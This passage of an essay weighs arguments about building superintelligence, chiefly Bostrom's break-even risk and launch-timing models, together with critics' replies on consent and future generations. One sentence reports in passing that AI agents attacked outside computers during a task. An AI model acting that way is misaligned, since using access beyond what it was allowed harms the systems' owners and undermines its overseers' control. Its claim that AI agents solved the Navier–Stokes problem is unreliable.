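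She also sees a dilemma for the machine's makers. Limiting it too much may remove the ability it needs to find a solution, but if they give it enough freedom to solve problems that people can't, it may choose goals that are bad for people. She concludes that it would be wrong to follow Eric Schmidt's proposal to make climate change worse now in the hope that a superintelligence will fix it later.

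Events have weakened parts of this argument. De Villiers-Botha doubted that skill with language would lead to scientific creativity, but AI systems built on language models have since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem without choosing their own goal, although the company's agents attacked outside computers during another task. She also suggests that trying to build superintelligence could lead to human extinction through climate change, which is hard to reconcile with data centres' small share of emissions.

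Her requirement that everyone find a solution acceptable is also too strict. Many parents objected to vaccination, but it still eradicated smallpox. A solution needs only enough support for people to carry it out. But she is right that anyone who expects a superintelligence to solve a political problem should be able to describe roughly how it would do so.

### What a superintelligence might do about politics

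Optimists can describe at least three ways a superintelligence might help with the world's problems. It might invent technologies so cheap that the political obstacles disappear, replace slow clinical trials with simulations, or broker agreements that people can't reach alone. The strength of the evidence for these three differs greatly.

Cheap technology has the best record. Amodei expects AI to make limiting climate change so much cheaper that many objections become irrelevant, and de Villiers-Botha accepts that this could happen. Technology had a similar effect in 1987, when countries agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. They found this much easier because companies were developing substitutes. People who don't care about the climate now also buy solar panels and batteries to save money.

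The same history shows why invention alone may not be enough. In *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding rapidly*, the IEA notes that government policy first drove the growth of clean energy and that low cost increasingly drives it now. Governments paid for solar panels when they were expensive, and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply by making millions of them, which later made the politics easier. Even so, cheap alternatives don't always replace fossil fuels, as America's return to coal shows.

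A new invention would also take time to spread. The United Nations estimates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. If a superintelligence invented a perfect energy source in 2032 and the world took 20 years to switch to it, emissions during the switch could add about 0.2°C, even if they fell steadily to zero.

There is much less evidence for simulated trials. Amodei suggests that AI could develop better animal and cell models, or even computer simulations, that accurately predict how people will respond to a drug. Second-stage trial results suggest that AI could not yet do this in 2023. Researchers would have to check any simulation against real patients before trusting it, so the first drugs would still need ordinary trials. If the simulation's predictions proved reliable, researchers could run smaller or fewer trials for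 later drugs. This gain would be gradual and would probably come first for diseases that researchers already understand well.

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can broker agreements. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on divisive public questions, and the AI wrote a statement that it predicted the whole group would support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussions.

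That is encouraging, but the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas a government might have to give up territory or weapons and trust an AI that a foreign company or rival power might have built. A superintelligence also can't settle the conflict over whether to race to build it, and under what rules, because governments have to decide that before it exists.

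## What would be lost by waiting or doing without

The best reply to the claim that humanity doesn't need a superintelligence is that people will die while humanity waits for one or does without it. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. More modest AI might eventually help human researchers find the same cures as a superintelligence would, but if that took several decades longer, it would be too late for most people now alive.

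Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI, develops this reply in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during an operation but will die before long without one. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play stays safe.

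He takes a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case people already alive. He chose this view to see what follows from it and leaves future generations for a separate analysis.

### The break-even risk

Suppose people have L₀ years left to live on average without superintelligence, and would have L₁ years if it went well. If there is a probability p that it kills everyone at once, launching it gives people (1 − p) × L₁ years on average. That is more than L₀ whenever

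p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if there is no catastrophe. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97 percent.

The figure of 40 is roughly the difference between the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73, and its median age, a little over 30. It is slightly too low, since people aged 30 can expect to live beyond 73, but using 45 would barely change the result. The figure of 1,400 comes from death rates among healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. About 0.07 percent of them die each year, and someone who kept that risk for life would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

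The arithmetic is sound, but it requires medicine that keeps people as healthy as 20-year-olds for many centuries. Bostrom admits that he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. Smaller gains give lower thresholds:

| Average years left if superintelligence goes well | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 60 | 33% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

Even the lowest of these is far above the 10 percent chance of extinction that alarms many AI researchers. At that risk, superintelligence would have to add only about four and a half years to the average life to break even.

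The threshold also varies by person. If success meant 200 more years for everyone, someone with 10 years left would break even at a 95 percent risk, and someone with 60 years left at 70 percent. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have the least to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch.

A risk can break even on life expectancy and still be unacceptable. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that the formula gives the same result for a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as for certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. The average is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the 40 expected without superintelligence, but most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replied that his test shows only what raises life expectancy,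 and that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading.

### How long to wait

The simple test compares launching now with never launching. But people could also launch later, after researchers had made AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying of other causes. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

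Here p₀ is the present chance of catastrophe, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before a successful launch (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly death rate after one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

If launching a superintelligence now has a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the risk at launch is still about 19 percent.

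Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. He discounts future years by 3 percent a year, because many people care less about the distant future. He assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. Finally, he lets each extra year of life count for less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The table adds these changes one at a time and also applies them to the choice between launching now and never:

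| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk is 50% and falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also count for less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

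Discounting matters most for the simple test. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, compared with about 18 for the 40 years people already expect. So the 97 percent figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

The timing models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. In these models, everyone has the same chance of dying each year. With 40 years left on average, that means 2.5 percent of people die annually. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. The real rate is lower because most deaths come in old age, and most people are not old.

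If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year reduces it by 2 percentage points. That gain barely exceeds the loss from people dying before the launch if we use Bostrom's death rate, but it is more than three times the loss if we use the real one. Putting the real rate into his simplest timing formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about a decade, by which time the risk has fallen to 6 or 7 percent. The correction still lengthens the wait when the model discounts the future, but by less.

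### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study and can use its abilities to help them. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI becomes available, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent for five years. In that version, the best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 5 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent.

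Bostrom therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before using it widely. Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023. But the rates in Bostrom's model are assumptions. If researchers learned little from the finished system, there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

Bostrom also thinks developers should plan how to respond to the results of safety tests instead of fixing a launch date, because the results could justify launching earlier or waiting longer. The tests would help only if the people in charge were willing to act on what they show.

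He lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse another when they needed it. Work might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer alone relatively attractive, because it ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years. A pause longer than the lead would probably need an agreement between companies or governments, which would face the same enforcement problems as any halt. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

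### Counting future generations

More than two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical waste* by counting everyone who might ever live. He argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe. Every year of delay therefore wastes a huge number of possible lives, but extinction would waste all of them. He concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should try to develop technology safely rather than quickly.

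For example, suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth 10 million years of flourishing on average. Waiting a century to achieve that reduction would gain far more years than it lost, although everyone now alive would die before the delay ended.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because their conclusions assume different moral views. The 2026 argument is also consistent with Bostrom's earlier thinking. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, he already thought that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

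Most people probably hold a view between these two, and a modest concern for future people is enough to overturn the advice to hurry. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated Bostrom's simplest timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the chance of extinction at launch fell from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

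### Dangers that build up during the wait

Humanity faces threats besides AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that could kill billions of people. If the chance of such a disaster were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 22 percent. Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. This gives even people who care mainly about future generations a reason not to wait forever.

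*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-time risk of launching AGI with the background risk people face every year until they launch it. Waiting makes sense while it improves the chance of a safe launch faster than other dangers reduce the chance of surviving until then. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

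Whether humanity should wait depends mainly on how large the other dangers are. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, and that superintelligence would remove all other threats of extinction. If those threats amount to 0.1 percent a year, humanity has the best chance of survival if it waits about 32 years, until the risk from AI is about 2 percent. If they amount to 1 percent a year, it should launch superintelligence immediately. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

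Many of the background dangers would also leave survivors. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be about as bad as a 50 percent chance of extinction if only people now alive counted, but much less bad if future generations counted too and the survivors' descendants could rebuild. People can reduce some of these risks without superintelligence, for instance with cleaner indoor air and better detection of outbreaks. AI short of superintelligence may also increase them, as Bostrom himself warns. If AI made biological weapons easier to build, it would have created part of the danger that superintelligence is supposed to end.

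### Long lives and other ways to reach them

Bostrom's simple model has only two outcomes after a launch: everyone dies, or everyone gets a very long life. But a superintelligence might be safe and still fail to defeat ageing. If a safe launch had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, the average would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 77 percent. It would fall further if only rich people could afford the treatments. One reader objected that the model also leaves out outcomes that could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the superintelligence.

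The test also assumes that people who do without superintelligence will keep dying at today's rate. If they had an even chance of getting the same 1,400 years from ordinary research and more limited AI, their average would be 720 years, and the break-even risk would be 49 percent. It is very uncertain whether medicine needs a superintelligence to extend lives that far, but the calculation depends heavily on the answer.

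Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, because most people alive today would still be there to benefit. But he says progress on such treatments has been slow. His critics reply that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely these treatments are.

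Some readers also suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If it worked, people could wait for superintelligence without losing their chance of a long life. Bostrom thinks existing methods may preserve people well enough, but notes that hardly anyone uses them.

### Descendants and consent

Olle Häggström makes the sharpest criticism of Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!*. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI, finds the paper's conclusions reckless. He accuses Bostrom of writing it so that he can encourage people to rush ahead and then, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring one moral view. He also fears that politicians and company leaders will take the paper's calculations literally.

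One of Häggström's main objections is that Bostrom measures outcomes by the length and quality of the lives of people now living, while many people also want humanity to continue after they die. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

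The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life, while a company that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of children and of people who would have refused. Bostrom addressed a related objection from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about consent.

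Supporters of a fast launch can answer that delay lacks universal consent too. A dying person who would gladly take the risk cannot opt out of a ban. But the cases differ, because killing someone is usually worse than failing to save them. Andreessen ignores this distinction when he claims that slowing AI amounts to murder.

On descendants, Bostrom says in the same discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as all of ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study each part separately. He argues in the paper that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. But this argument covers only living relatives.

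Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a tiny chance of immortality. Suppose people in 1300 had found a potion with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. Drinking it would have given them an average of 70 years, far more than most could otherwise expect. If only people alive at the time counted, they should have drunk it, and almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

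Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, so government behavior is closer to the person-affecting view than to a view that counts everyone equally. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

### Keeping the option open

Aguirre points out that a catastrophe is irreversible and a delay is not. This matters most when people expect to learn something useful by waiting. Suppose people have 40 more years to live without superintelligence, and 100 with it if it goes well. The risk of catastrophe is either 5 or 75 percent, with equal probability, and researchers will know which in two years. Launching now gives people 60 years on average. Waiting, and then launching only if the risk is 5 percent, gives them about 67, even allowing for those who die in the meantime.

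A delay can't be undone for the people who die during it, and Bostrom worries that the delay might never end. He compares humanity to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If the people deciding were always fairly young and healthy, each generation might prefer to wait a little longer, while the old and the ill kept dying.
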